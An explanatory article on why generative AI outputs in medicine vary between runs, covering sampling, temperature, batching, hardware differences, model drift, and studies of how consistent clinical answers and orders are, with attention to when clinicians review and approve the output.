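# Variable outputs from generative AI in medicine: operating limits, uncertainty disclosure and human approval

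## How a language model writes clinical text, and where it is used

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to an input, one small piece at a time. Developers build it by fitting a very large set of numerical weights to a very large body of text. The finished model can draft a letter, summarise a patient's record or answer a question about a drug. Large language models are a type of generative artificial intelligence, which produces new text, images or sound. Hospitals, clinicians and patients now use language models every day.

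Unlike most earlier medical software, these models can produce different outputs from the same input and settings. Engineers call this non-determinism, and call each complete generation from an input a run. Medical device rules, safety testing and clinical habits developed around software that gives the same output every time. A hospital that adopts a generative model therefore has to decide where the model may operate, how to disclose its uncertainty, what to record, and who must approve an output before it affects a patient.

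### Drawing text one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A token is often a common word, and sometimes part of a longer word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. A drug name such as hydrochlorothiazide usually takes several tokens. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next, and these probabilities add up to one.

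Suppose a draft prescription reads "amoxicillin 500 mg, one capsule". The model might give a probability of 0.80 to "three" (as in three times a day), 0.15 to "twice", and spread the remaining 0.05 over everything else. These numbers are invented, but the procedure is the real one. Software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The loop runs until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is then a product:

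P(text | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × … × P(token n | input, tokens 1 to n−1)

Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so an early difference affects the text that follows. If the model writes "twice" in one run, the later lines on how many capsules to dispense will tend to fit a twice-daily course. Small chances of variation also add up over a long text. In a 200-token note where the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, the chance that a run picks the most likely token every time is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. Most departures would replace a word with a harmless synonym, but a few could affect a dose, the side of the body, or the word "not". A setting called temperature changes these probabilities, and variation also has other causes.

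*Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also describes generative output as probabilistic predictions about relationships between words or other elements of the training data. Some of those relationships come from material with no bearing on the clinical question. The paper contrasts generative models with older models in medical devices, such as those that classify an image or predict a risk, which engineers generally consider reproducible even when nobody can fully explain them.

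Suppose a rule-based calculator doses paracetamol for children at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a fixed ceiling. If a nurse enters 18 kg, it returns 270 mg, and it will do so every time, on every machine that runs the same program. A pharmacist can read the rule, and one correct test at 18 kg is enough to verify that dose until somebody changes the software. A language model may well write 270 mg nearly every time too, but it generates the answer by sampling tokens, so a passed test shows only that one run was correct.

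### Four uses in care

Drafting notes and messages is the use with the best adoption figures. An ambient scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinician's note. KFF Health News described a patient in Media, Pennsylvania, whose doctor showed her such a draft at the end of a 30-minute appointment, with sections for her history, the examination, and a plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reported that 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic, the country's largest vendor of electronic health records, were adopters in June 2025 (1,744 of 2,784). This count is generous because it includes hospitals whose parent health system had installed a tool or was still installing one.

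Clinicians who have access to an AI tool also do not necessarily use it often. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* summarises a study of more than 1,800 clinicians with AI scribes, only 32% of whom used the scribe in more than half of their visits. HIT Consultant cites a 2026 survey of more than 3,100 physicians by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, in which use of voice-based documentation rose from 20% to 29% in under a year.

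At Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, Epic's assistant also drafts plain-language explanations of laboratory and imaging results for patients, which clinicians then edit. Memorial Hermann (2026) reports 32% fewer follow-up messages about test results when clinicians began from the draft. This figure is self-reported, and clinicians may have used the draft more often for simple results.

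OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, is the leading product for answering clinicians' own questions. Sacra's *OpenEvidence at $50M/year growing 30% MoM* gives the example of asking which antibiotic is best for pneumonia in a patient who has cerebral palsy and depends on a tracheostomy (a breathing tube in the neck). The review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* describes the method as retrieval-augmented generation on curated sources. Software fetches relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer with citations. The passages change the probabilities of the tokens the model can choose, usually for the better, but the model still generates the answer one token at a time.

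OpenEvidence told NBC News that about 650,000 US physicians, roughly two-thirds of the total, now use it, and that they consulted it during nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026 (Boing Boing, *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice*, 2026). Currier (2026), in *Have a Thorny Medical Question?*, quotes a New York Times report of 30 million questions and consultations in May, nearly twice the volume of six months earlier. The company supplied these figures, which do not show how often an answer changed a treatment.

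Patients ask for advice on an even larger scale. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask its chatbot health-related questions. Since July 2026, US users have been able to connect their medical records and ask, for example, how a new blood result compares with earlier ones. The 300 million include people who want a healthier routine or help preparing for an appointment, so the figure does not measure medical decisions. A survey by OpenAI comes closer. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that 3 in 5 US adults in the survey had used AI tools for their health in the previous three months, and that 55% of those users had checked or explored symptoms. No clinician reads the answers in these conversations before the patient does.

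The newest use is the AI agent, which *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Scott, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) defines as software that can make decisions, plan actions and carry out tasks with minimal human intervention. The first versions in health records have less autonomy. In February 2026 Epic released AI Charting, which listens to the visit, drafts the note and queues up orders. Oracle, a rival vendor, added a similar function the same month. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* lists the orders it can draft, which are laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions, follow-up appointments and referrals. If a doctor tells a patient that she wants a blood count and will renew a tablet, she should find both orders waiting on her screen. Epic requires clinicians to review suggested orders before placing them, one of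 its vice presidents told Healthcare Dive, and Oracle describes its orders as drafts for a physician to approve.

Order-writing is much less common than note-writing. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026) reports that at least seven organisations were using Epic's tool at its release, and Epic's *Real results right now* (2026) reports that Houston Methodist began using it for bedside nursing in March. According to the same post, more than 85% of Epic's customers use some of its AI, a figure that includes billing tools and chart summaries. Still, Epic held over 42% of the US acute care hospital market in 2024, so a function built into its software can spread quickly. Agents that work across several programs are being tested. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, describes agents that operate health record systems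 and insurers' portals to handle referrals and prior authorizations, the approvals insurers require before paying for a treatment.

### When text becomes an action

Scott and colleagues rank the clinical uses of generative AI by type of task, from lowest to highest risk to patients: clerical drafting, hospital operations, safety monitoring, support for clinical decisions, and advice to laypeople. Because the outputs vary, it also matters what checks each one goes through before it reaches the patient.

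Harm here combines the probability of an injury with its severity. The probability depends on the chance that a run produces a bad output, the chance that nobody catches it, and the chance that it then injures someone. If an ordering system writes a wrong dose in 1 run out of 100 and nobody reviews its output, 100 wrong doses reach patients in every 10,000 orders. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of these errors reduces that number to 10, although the model and its variation stay the same.

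When a model drafts text for a clinician to read, the clinician can catch and correct many of its errors. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care, a model drafted nightly summaries of patients' hospital stays for 11 physicians, who gave safety feedback on 100 of them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the physicians flagged omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%, yet rated 88% as having no potential for harm. The researchers judged that physicians could spot the omissions on review and that none had altered immediate management. The pilot was small and relied on ratings from the doctors who used the tool, but its results are consistent with the ordinary experience of correcting a colleague's draft.

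A queued order gives the clinician less information to judge it by. It is already in its final form and takes effect with one click. The clinician sees the output of only one run, and nothing on the screen shows whether another run on the same conversation would have produced a different dose or no order.

Some systems now issue prescriptions before a person reviews them. Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot in Utah in October 2026 in which an app scans a patient's face, scores the acne, chooses among eight topical medicines and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, the review takes place weekly, after the prescriptions are sent, and it is later reduced to a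 monthly check of at least 10%. A later review can correct a prescription, but the patient may already have used the medicine.

The danger of an autonomous step depends partly on how severe the harm from an error would be. Kayser (2026) reports in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that Amazon's phone agents now handle patients' calls without staff. If an agent books the wrong slot, the usual result is a wasted morning. Nolla's chief executive defends his pilot on the same ground, saying that the most likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling.

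That defence fails for high-impact actions, which are steps that can seriously harm a patient if they are wrong, such as a prescription, a dose change or a decision not to send someone to hospital. A wrong prescription for a blood thinner or insulin can do far more harm than one for an acne cream. A person can also make the decision about hospital alone, without an AI agent or a medical order, by reading on a phone that chest pain can wait until Monday and staying at home.

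### Variable answers and wrong answers

An answer that changes between runs is a separate fault from an answer that is wrong, and Scott and colleagues list the first as a risk under consistency and the second under reliability. In another paracetamol example, a child's chart gives a weight of 40 lb, or about 18 kg. The accepted range is 10 to 15 mg per kilogram, so any single dose from about 180 to 270 mg is right. A clinician asks a model for the dose many times.

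| | Every run is acceptable | Some or all runs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | 270 mg in every run | 600 mg in every run, because the model treats 40 lb as 40 kg |
| **Variable** | 200 mg in some runs, 250 mg in others | 270 mg in most runs, 600 mg in the rest |

The child who gets 200 mg one day and 250 mg the next comes to no harm, although a parent may wonder why the dose changed. The stable 600 mg is more than double the highest accepted dose, but its consistency makes it look trustworthy. Hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, can vary between runs or stay the same. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) traces them to the way these systems predict words. A false statement that is probable enough will recur across runs. The book also warns that a chatbot may give identical replies to patients who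 have similar symptoms but different medical histories.

Testers can find variation by comparing runs with one another, but to find errors they need to compare the runs with a known correct answer. If the 600 mg dose appears in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, while ten independent runs have about an 89% chance of showing it at least once. If every run gives 600 mg, even a thousand runs will not reveal an error unless somebody knows the right dose. Removing the variation does not make a system correct either, because a model that varies between 270 mg and 600 mg could settle on either dose when forced to give a single answer.

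## Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model's output varies partly by design, because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Developers can reduce this randomness or switch it off. Outputs often vary even then, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic depends on how busy the server is. Differences in hardware, software and retrieved documents add more variation, and a vendor may change the system itself over weeks or months.

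### Sampling

For each position in the text, the model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(score i / T) ÷ [exp(score 1 / T) + exp(score 2 / T) + … + exp(score V / T)]

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is the temperature. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

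If only "three", "twice" and "four" can come next in the earlier amoxicillin prescription, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at a temperature of 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. These add up to 11.11, so "three" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponentials are calculated, which widens the gaps between the scores. A temperature of 2 halves the scores and narrows the gaps.

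| Temperature | "three" (score 2) | "twice" (score 1) | "four" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Rounding makes some rows add up to 101%. The tokens rank in the same order in every row, so lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more frequent whether or not it is right.

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software skips the formula and takes the token with the highest score. Engineers call this greedy decoding. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) points out that it should in theory make the output deterministic.

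Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to total 100%. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "three" and "twice" together reach 91%, so the software drops "four". It then draws "three" with a probability of 73% or "twice" with a probability of 27%.

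The software uses a random number between 0 and 1 to draw each token. In the example at temperature 1, without top-p, a number below 0.67 selects "three", a number from 0.67 to 0.91 selects "twice", and anything higher selects "four". Computers generate these numbers with a formula that starts from a value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. If a seed produces 0.70 at this position, every run with that seed will select "twice", as long as the probabilities stay the same. Temperature, top-p and the seed are decoding parameters, the settings that control how the software chooses each token.

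*Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of temperature by giving several small medical models 91 multiple-choice exam questions about hormone disorders in children. Each model answered every question ten times at each of three temperatures. The most accurate model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, chose the same option in all ten runs on 25 questions at a temperature of 0.3, 18 at 0.6 and 14 at 1.0. Its accuracy remained stable even as its answers became less consistent. The other models lost accuracy as the temperature rose, and one mostly stopped giving final answers at 1.0.

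### Arithmetic and server load

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real formats use binary, but the order of addition still affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, demonstrates this by adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals.

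Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that divide calculations among many cores. The calculations that a model uses to write text rarely depend on which core finishes first. When engineers at Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last digit. The lab argues against the common explanation that outputs usually vary because a GPU splits a sum among its cores and adds the partial results in whatever order the cores finish.

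The engineers traced the variation to batching. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together in a batch, and the batch is larger when more people are using the service. To keep the chip fully occupied, the software splits long sums among the cores differently for small and large batches. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, which slightly changes the scores. A doctor who asks the same question on a busy Monday morning and a quiet Sunday night may therefore get different scores for the same tokens, although no information passes from other people's requests into hers.

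These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token scores highest, but they can when two tokens have almost equal scores. If "three" scores 2.0001 and "twice" scores 2.0000, a rounding difference of 0.0002 can reverse their order, and greedy decoding will then choose "twice". Since each token depends on those before it, the rest of the prescription can change too.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. The count of 80 includes any difference in wording, so it does not show how many outputs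 differed in their facts.

The company's remedy is batch-invariant computation, in which the software adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. For example, attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, might have to process 1,000 stored tokens. Depending on the load, ordinary software may split them into four blocks of 250 or into a different number of blocks. The batch-invariant version always uses the same block size, such as 256, which gives three full blocks and a remainder of 232. With this method, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

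The method is slower than ordinary processing. In a separate test on one GPU with a smaller model, ordinary software produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with improved attention took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The engineers had made little effort to optimise the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon described a deterministic mode built on this work for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can switch on such a mode, but one that rents a model through a cloud service depends on the vendor to offer it.

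Weaker evidence also suggests that the server contributes to the variation. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated everyday, non-medical prompts 20 to 30 times at temperature zero on a hosted model, gpt-4o-mini, and on a Llama model run locally, one request at a time. The number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for the hosted model and 0.09 for the local one. Perfect repetition would give 0.03 to 0.05, because identical runs still count as one distinct text. The local model therefore varied slightly even though its batch size never changed, which the batching explanation does not predict. The evidence is also limited because the comparison involves two different models and the measure counts a text as new even if the only change is a harmless synonym.

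### Hardware, software and retrieved text

Engineers use "repeatability" to mean agreement between runs under identical conditions, and "reproducibility" to mean agreement when a condition changes, such as the hardware, the hospital or the wording of the prompt. A model can have good repeatability on one computer and still answer differently on another.

D'Amario and colleagues found this when they ran four of their models on a second computer, with greedy decoding, the same prompts and the same model files on both machines. The first machine had version 11.8 of CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's chips, and the second had version 12.8. Between 45% and 75% of the answers matched, depending on the model. For HuatuoGPT-o1-8B the figure was 60%, so its answers differed on about 36 of the 91 questions.

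Accuracy hardly changed. The largest difference was a gain of about four percentage points, which chance could produce on 91 questions. The models answered only about a third of the questions correctly on either machine, so many changes could have replaced one wrong option with another, while gains and losses among the correct answers largely cancelled out. A hospital that compared only the accuracy of the two installations would have missed the changed answers.

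The paper attributes the shift to the CUDA version, but the second computer also had a different GPU and different mathematical libraries, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of CUDA. Models that know a subject poorly may also have more near-ties between options than stronger models, so these figures may overstate the problem for the systems that hospitals buy. But the team saw a similar effect on a single computer when two functions in the same software library ran the same model, both with greedy decoding. The texts started identically and then diverged, in some cases ending with a different option.

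Cloud customers usually cannot see which machine handles a request. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in May and June 2026 through Amazon's Bedrock service, which offered no seed setting. The models had to remove names, dates and other identifying details from the notes of children with cancer, so each output was a long copy of the original note. The paper lists floating-point rounding and routing requests to different kinds of hardware as sources of variation. In outputs this long, a changed token early on can amplify that variation.

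Quality varied little between runs when a model processed each note once. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of identifiers that the model removed with the share of its removals that were correct. Across five repeats at temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average F1 score of 0.918, with a standard deviation of 0.001. When the same model also checked and rewrote its first output, the average was 0.904 and the standard deviation rose to 0.043. In three runs of this two-step process, the number of removals that were wrong according to the answer key ranged from 532 to 1,524. Variation in the first step changes the input to the second, so a process with many steps, such as an AI agent's work, can be much less stable than its individual steps.

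Retrieved documents and tools can change the model's input even when the user types the same question. A clinician may ask the same question about pneumonia on two days, but if the medical library has added a new guideline in between, the model receives different passages and may recommend a different antibiotic. An agent that looks up a patient's kidney function before suggesting a dose will receive a new value after the next blood test. Some of this variation is desirable, since a dose should change when the kidneys fail. But a tester who repeats only the typed question cannot tell whether the model or the retrieved material caused a new answer. To test the model alone, the tester has to save the retrieved text and supply it unchanged in every run.

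### Drift

Drift is a change in a system's behaviour over time, for example after a vendor updates the model. *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models* (Aronson, Machini and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, August 2024) was one of the first hospital studies to measure it. The researchers, mainly at Mass General Brigham in Boston, tested the GPT-4 models of winter 2023–24, so their results are a historical case rather than a guide to current performance.

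The team wanted help reading the literature on genetic variants, the differences in DNA that may cause disease. They paired each of 72 articles with one variant, and a geneticist or genetic counsellor had already classified every pair. The team first asked GPT-4 whether the article contained laboratory evidence on how the variant affects the body's proteins. If GPT-4 found such evidence, they used a second prompt to ask whether the evidence suggested that the variant was harmful, harmless or something in between. They set the temperature to zero and ran the whole test 29 times between December 2023 and February 2024, on three versions of the model.

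The results changed within days and between days. For the last 20 runs, which all used GPT-4 Turbo, the researchers also fixed the seed, and the vendor's identifier for the system configuration stayed the same, but the results still differed. On average the model found 92.2% of the 47 articles that contained evidence, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points between runs, so it missed three or four in a typical run. These averages do not show whether it missed the same articles every time, which would be a stable error, or different ones.

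Variation was larger when GPT-4 labelled evidence as pointing to a harmless variant, the judgement that matters most to a patient. These labels agreed with the human classification 76.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. A single test could easily have given a figure near 85% or 68%. Mass General Brigham's summary, *Generative AI “Drift” and “Nondeterminism” Inconsistencies Are Important Considerations in Healthcare Applications*, warns that approving a tool based on a single run of a test set could be unsafe.

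The evidence for drift is weaker than the evidence for non-determinism. Several measures seemed to shift from day to day until 22 January 2024 and then settled. Aronson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary variation between runs could explain the early shifts, because they had run GPT-4 Turbo only twice before that date. They had also just updated their own software library and begun to fix the seed, so the change may not have come from the vendor.

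A few runs are not enough to detect drift. When GPT-4 reported that an article contained no evidence, it was right 86.3% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs. If runs vary independently, the difference between two single runs on different days has a standard deviation of 3.1 × √2, or about 4.4 points, even if nothing has changed. Averaging five runs on each day reduces that standard deviation to about 2 points, which makes a real change easier to see.

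Drift remains a practical problem because customers do not control the vendor's updates. The Boston team warned that a hospital may not know about some changes to a cloud system and may not understand the scope of others. Palacios and colleagues gave their test dates as well as the exact identifier of every model they used in 2026, because Amazon's service can update a model without changing its identifier. A version name in a hospital's records may therefore not be enough to identify the system that wrote a note.

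### What fixed settings can and cannot do

Access to the settings differs between models and services. In early 2024 the Boston researchers could fix both the temperature and the seed for GPT-4 Turbo. In mid-2026 Palacios and colleagues could not set a seed for any of their eight models. Seven accepted a temperature of zero, but Claude Opus 4.8 rejected it with the message that temperature "is deprecated for this model". This evidence comes from a single cloud service, and another service may offer different settings for the same model. A hospital that plans to rely on a fixed temperature or seed needs to check that the exact model and service it will use allow it.

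Full determinism, where available, makes faults easier to investigate. If a model writes a wrong dose, an engineer can repeat the run, get the same dose and look for the cause. If the same saved input later gives a different output, something in the system has changed. When outputs normally vary, a repeat run may not reproduce the wrong dose, and a different output doesn't show that the system has changed.

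A fixed seed does not make an answer more likely to be right. In the amoxicillin example, "twice" had a 24% chance, but a seed that produces 0.70 makes it the answer every time that run is repeated. A fixed seed also does little to change how often each answer appears across a large group of patients. Their notes differ in length, so a different random number from the series decides the dose in each one. If the model gives "twice" a 24% probability in all of these notes, it will appear in about 24% of them, with or without a fixed seed.

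Greedy decoding would write "three" in all of those notes, whether or not it was correct. Tests with known answers show how often models can repeat the same error. Pinhanez and colleagues asked small models 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, ten times each, and counted an answer as consistent if at least nine runs agreed. At a temperature of 0.3, the medical model MedLlama3 was consistent on 96% of the questions, but its consistent answer was wrong on 24% of all questions. Another medical model, BioMistral-7B, was consistently wrong on 49%. Both models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so these percentages do not apply to those.

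Fixed settings also make outputs repeatable only when the input is exactly the same. A new wording changes the scores, which can change the selected token, whether the model uses greedy decoding or samples with the same random numbers. D'Amario and colleagues tested this at temperature zero by slightly changing the syntax of their prompt. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B answered 35% of the questions correctly with either wording, but gave the same answer to both versions on only 64% of the questions. When the researchers kept the original wording but removed the letters A to E from the answer options, agreement fell to 48%. Two clinicians who describe the same child in slightly different words could therefore get different advice, even from a system that always gives the same output for identical input.

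## How much clinical answers and orders vary between runs

Two runs of a model on the same patient can differ in their wording, their meaning, the decision they recommend or the action that follows. Researchers who compare wording find far more variation than those who compare decisions, so a claim that a model is "70% consistent" means little unless the reader knows what was compared.

| Level | Two runs that count as different | Typical measure |
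|---|---|---|
| Wording | "One capsule three times a day" and "Take one capsule, three times daily" | Share of texts that are identical |
| Meaning | "Ibuprofen is safe with this drug" and "Avoid ibuprofen with this drug" | Similarity score calculated by a second model |
| Decision | "Operate" and "Start chemotherapy" | Share of runs that recommend the same option |
| Action | An order for a blood test, and no order | Share of tasks in which the orders differ |

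### Wording and meaning

The wording of answers changes in almost every run, even at low temperatures. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) gave five small models 100 consumer health questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Four were open models with 4 to 12 billion weights, and the fifth was GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model. Depending on the model and the set of questions, between 76% and 99% of the answers were distinct, not counting differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation.

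Researchers compare meanings by using a second model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The runs in Buskila's study averaged 0.94 to 0.97 on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1. He concludes that the models were mostly rewording the same answers.

But Buskila warns that this kind of score rarely falls very low. When he compared the models' answers with reference answers written by experts, every model scored 0.84 or 0.85 for similarity. A separate model rated the same answers for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages were only 0.45 to 0.76. A partly wrong answer can therefore have a similarity score of about 0.85. Two prescriptions that differ by one digit share almost all their words and may score much higher, so a score of 0.95 can't rule out a change of dose.

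How much clinical notes vary between runs depends on the model. In *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025), Carandang, Araña and colleagues had 12 models write a note from each of 112 role-played consultations, ten times each at a temperature of zero. For a typical consultation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never wrote the same note twice, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small Llama models wrote identical notes every time. All 12 models scored above 96% for similarity of meaning between runs. Llama 3.2-1B, one of the models that wrote identical notes, produced the notes least similar to those of human experts. All these models are now old, and several are very small.

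A high similarity score can mean either that a model rewords similar answers or that it repeats them word for word. Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, had three commercial models each write 20 exercise plans for each of six people at a temperature of zero. GPT-4.1 never repeated a text, while 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts and 27.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's were distinct. GPT-4.1 and Gemini nevertheless had almost the same similarity scores, 0.955 and 0.950. For a patient with knee arthritis and a risk of falls, Gemini wrote only two distinct plans in 20 runs.

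In Lee's study, 84% of GPT-4.1's plans for the four people with medical problems prescribed low-intensity aerobic exercise and 15% prescribed moderate intensity. Lee pooled the four patients' results, so some of that split may reflect differences between patients rather than between runs.

### Measuring meaning and probability separately

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes four scores, each from 0 to 1. Two measure repeatability and two measure reproducibility, which in this study means agreement when the prompt changes. Each pair has a semantic score, based on the meaning of the outputs, and an internal score, based on the probabilities from which the software draws each token.

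For semantic repeatability, the researchers run the same prompt R times and convert each output into an embedding. They then calculate the cosine similarity of every pair, which ranges from −1 to 1, and rescale the average:

Semantic repeatability = (average cosine similarity + 1) ÷ 2

With 100 runs there are 4,950 pairs. The rescaling makes scores look high, since an average similarity of 0.80 becomes 0.90.

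Internal repeatability relies on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

H = −[p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ]

Here p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely tokens. If two tokens have a 50% chance each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a 99% chance and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. The researchers average the entropy over all positions and all runs, divide it by its highest possible value, log₂ k, and subtract the result from 1. They set k to 30, so a model that always gave two tokens a 50% chance each would score 1 − 1/4.91, or about 0.80.

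To measure reproducibility, the team used five prompts that asked for different styles of reasoning, such as listing the possible diagnoses or updating probabilities as evidence arrives. The semantic score compares the average embedding for each prompt, while the internal score compares only the average entropies. The internal score therefore does not measure whether the diagnosis stayed the same, since two prompts could lead to different diagnoses with the same entropy and get a perfect score.

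Shyr and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and the very small Llama 3.2-1B at a temperature of 0.5. They used 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam, without the answer options, and 90 unpublished cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients whose illness doctors had been unable to diagnose. They ran each model on every question and case 100 times with each of five prompts, producing 912,000 outputs.

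Repeatability was mostly unrelated to accuracy. For four of the five prompts, GPT-4's repeatability scores did not differ significantly between exam questions it had diagnosed correctly and those it had got wrong. For the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, internal repeatability was higher on the questions it had diagnosed correctly. The accuracy labels came from an earlier study in which physicians had marked GPT-4's answers, so they do not measure the accuracy of the 100 new runs.

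The paper's abstract also states that answers varied less for rare-disease cases than for exam questions. The detailed results support a narrower claim, that scores for rare-disease cases differed less between prompts. This may be because the case descriptions were longer and more detailed than the exam questions. Similarly, *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that short patient descriptions produced more variation than long ones.

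### Treatment decisions

An embedding score does not show whether the recommended treatment changed. Landon and three colleagues tested for such changes in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (2025). They wrote four short cases about hospital patients in which good doctors might disagree, and ran each case five times on each of six models. Some models changed their recommendation in two of the five runs. OpenEvidence, the chatbot for clinicians, was the most consistent, and each of the other five models changed its recommendation on at least one case. In a summary for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the team wrote that differences between models were less surprising than differences between runs of the same model.

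A larger experiment on antibiotics ranked the tools differently. In *Reproducibility of AI-generated antibiotic recommendations in standardised clinical scenarios*, Russo (2026) submitted 12 infection cases 100 times each to ChatGPT-5.2 and OpenEvidence through their ordinary websites. ChatGPT chose the same antibiotic in all 100 runs for five cases, and OpenEvidence did so for only one. In the most variable cases, two answers picked at random had an 81% chance of differing, about the same as if the tool had chosen equally often among five answers.

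OpenEvidence's answers were less repeatable than ChatGPT's but more often correct. Three infectious disease specialists, who did not know which tool had written each answer, judged 54.8% of OpenEvidence's antibiotic choices correct and 35.7% of ChatGPT's. When the length of treatment also had to be correct, the figures fell to 33.4% and 19.0%.

If the specialists gave identical choices the same mark, ChatGPT must also have chosen the same wrong antibiotic in all 100 runs for at least one patient. Its five unanimous cases account for 500 of its 1,200 answers, or 41.7%. If all five choices had been right, its accuracy would have been at least 41.7%, but it was 35.7%.

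OpenEvidence may have done better in Landon's study because the questions there offered a choice between broad plans, which leaves less room for variation than a choice among many drugs. Landon's team also had only 20 answers from each model, and the products may have changed between the two studies. Russo's 2,400 answers come from only 12 cases, so testing 12 other infections could produce a different ranking.

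*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* describes a test of four leading models on 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. The researchers asked each of the models for a treatment recommendation four times and compared the last three answers with the first. They also compared the models' advice with the decision of the hospital's tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a plan for each patient.

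| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | Agreement with the tumour board |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | not compared here |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 72.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro's recommendation changed between runs for about 14 of the 107 patients, and GPT-4o's for about 32. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, still matched the board's recommendations slightly more often than GPT-5.2 or Gemini did. Gemini's greater stability did not bring it closer to the board, though the gap of six patients between it and GPT-4o is too small to show that GPT-4o gives better advice.

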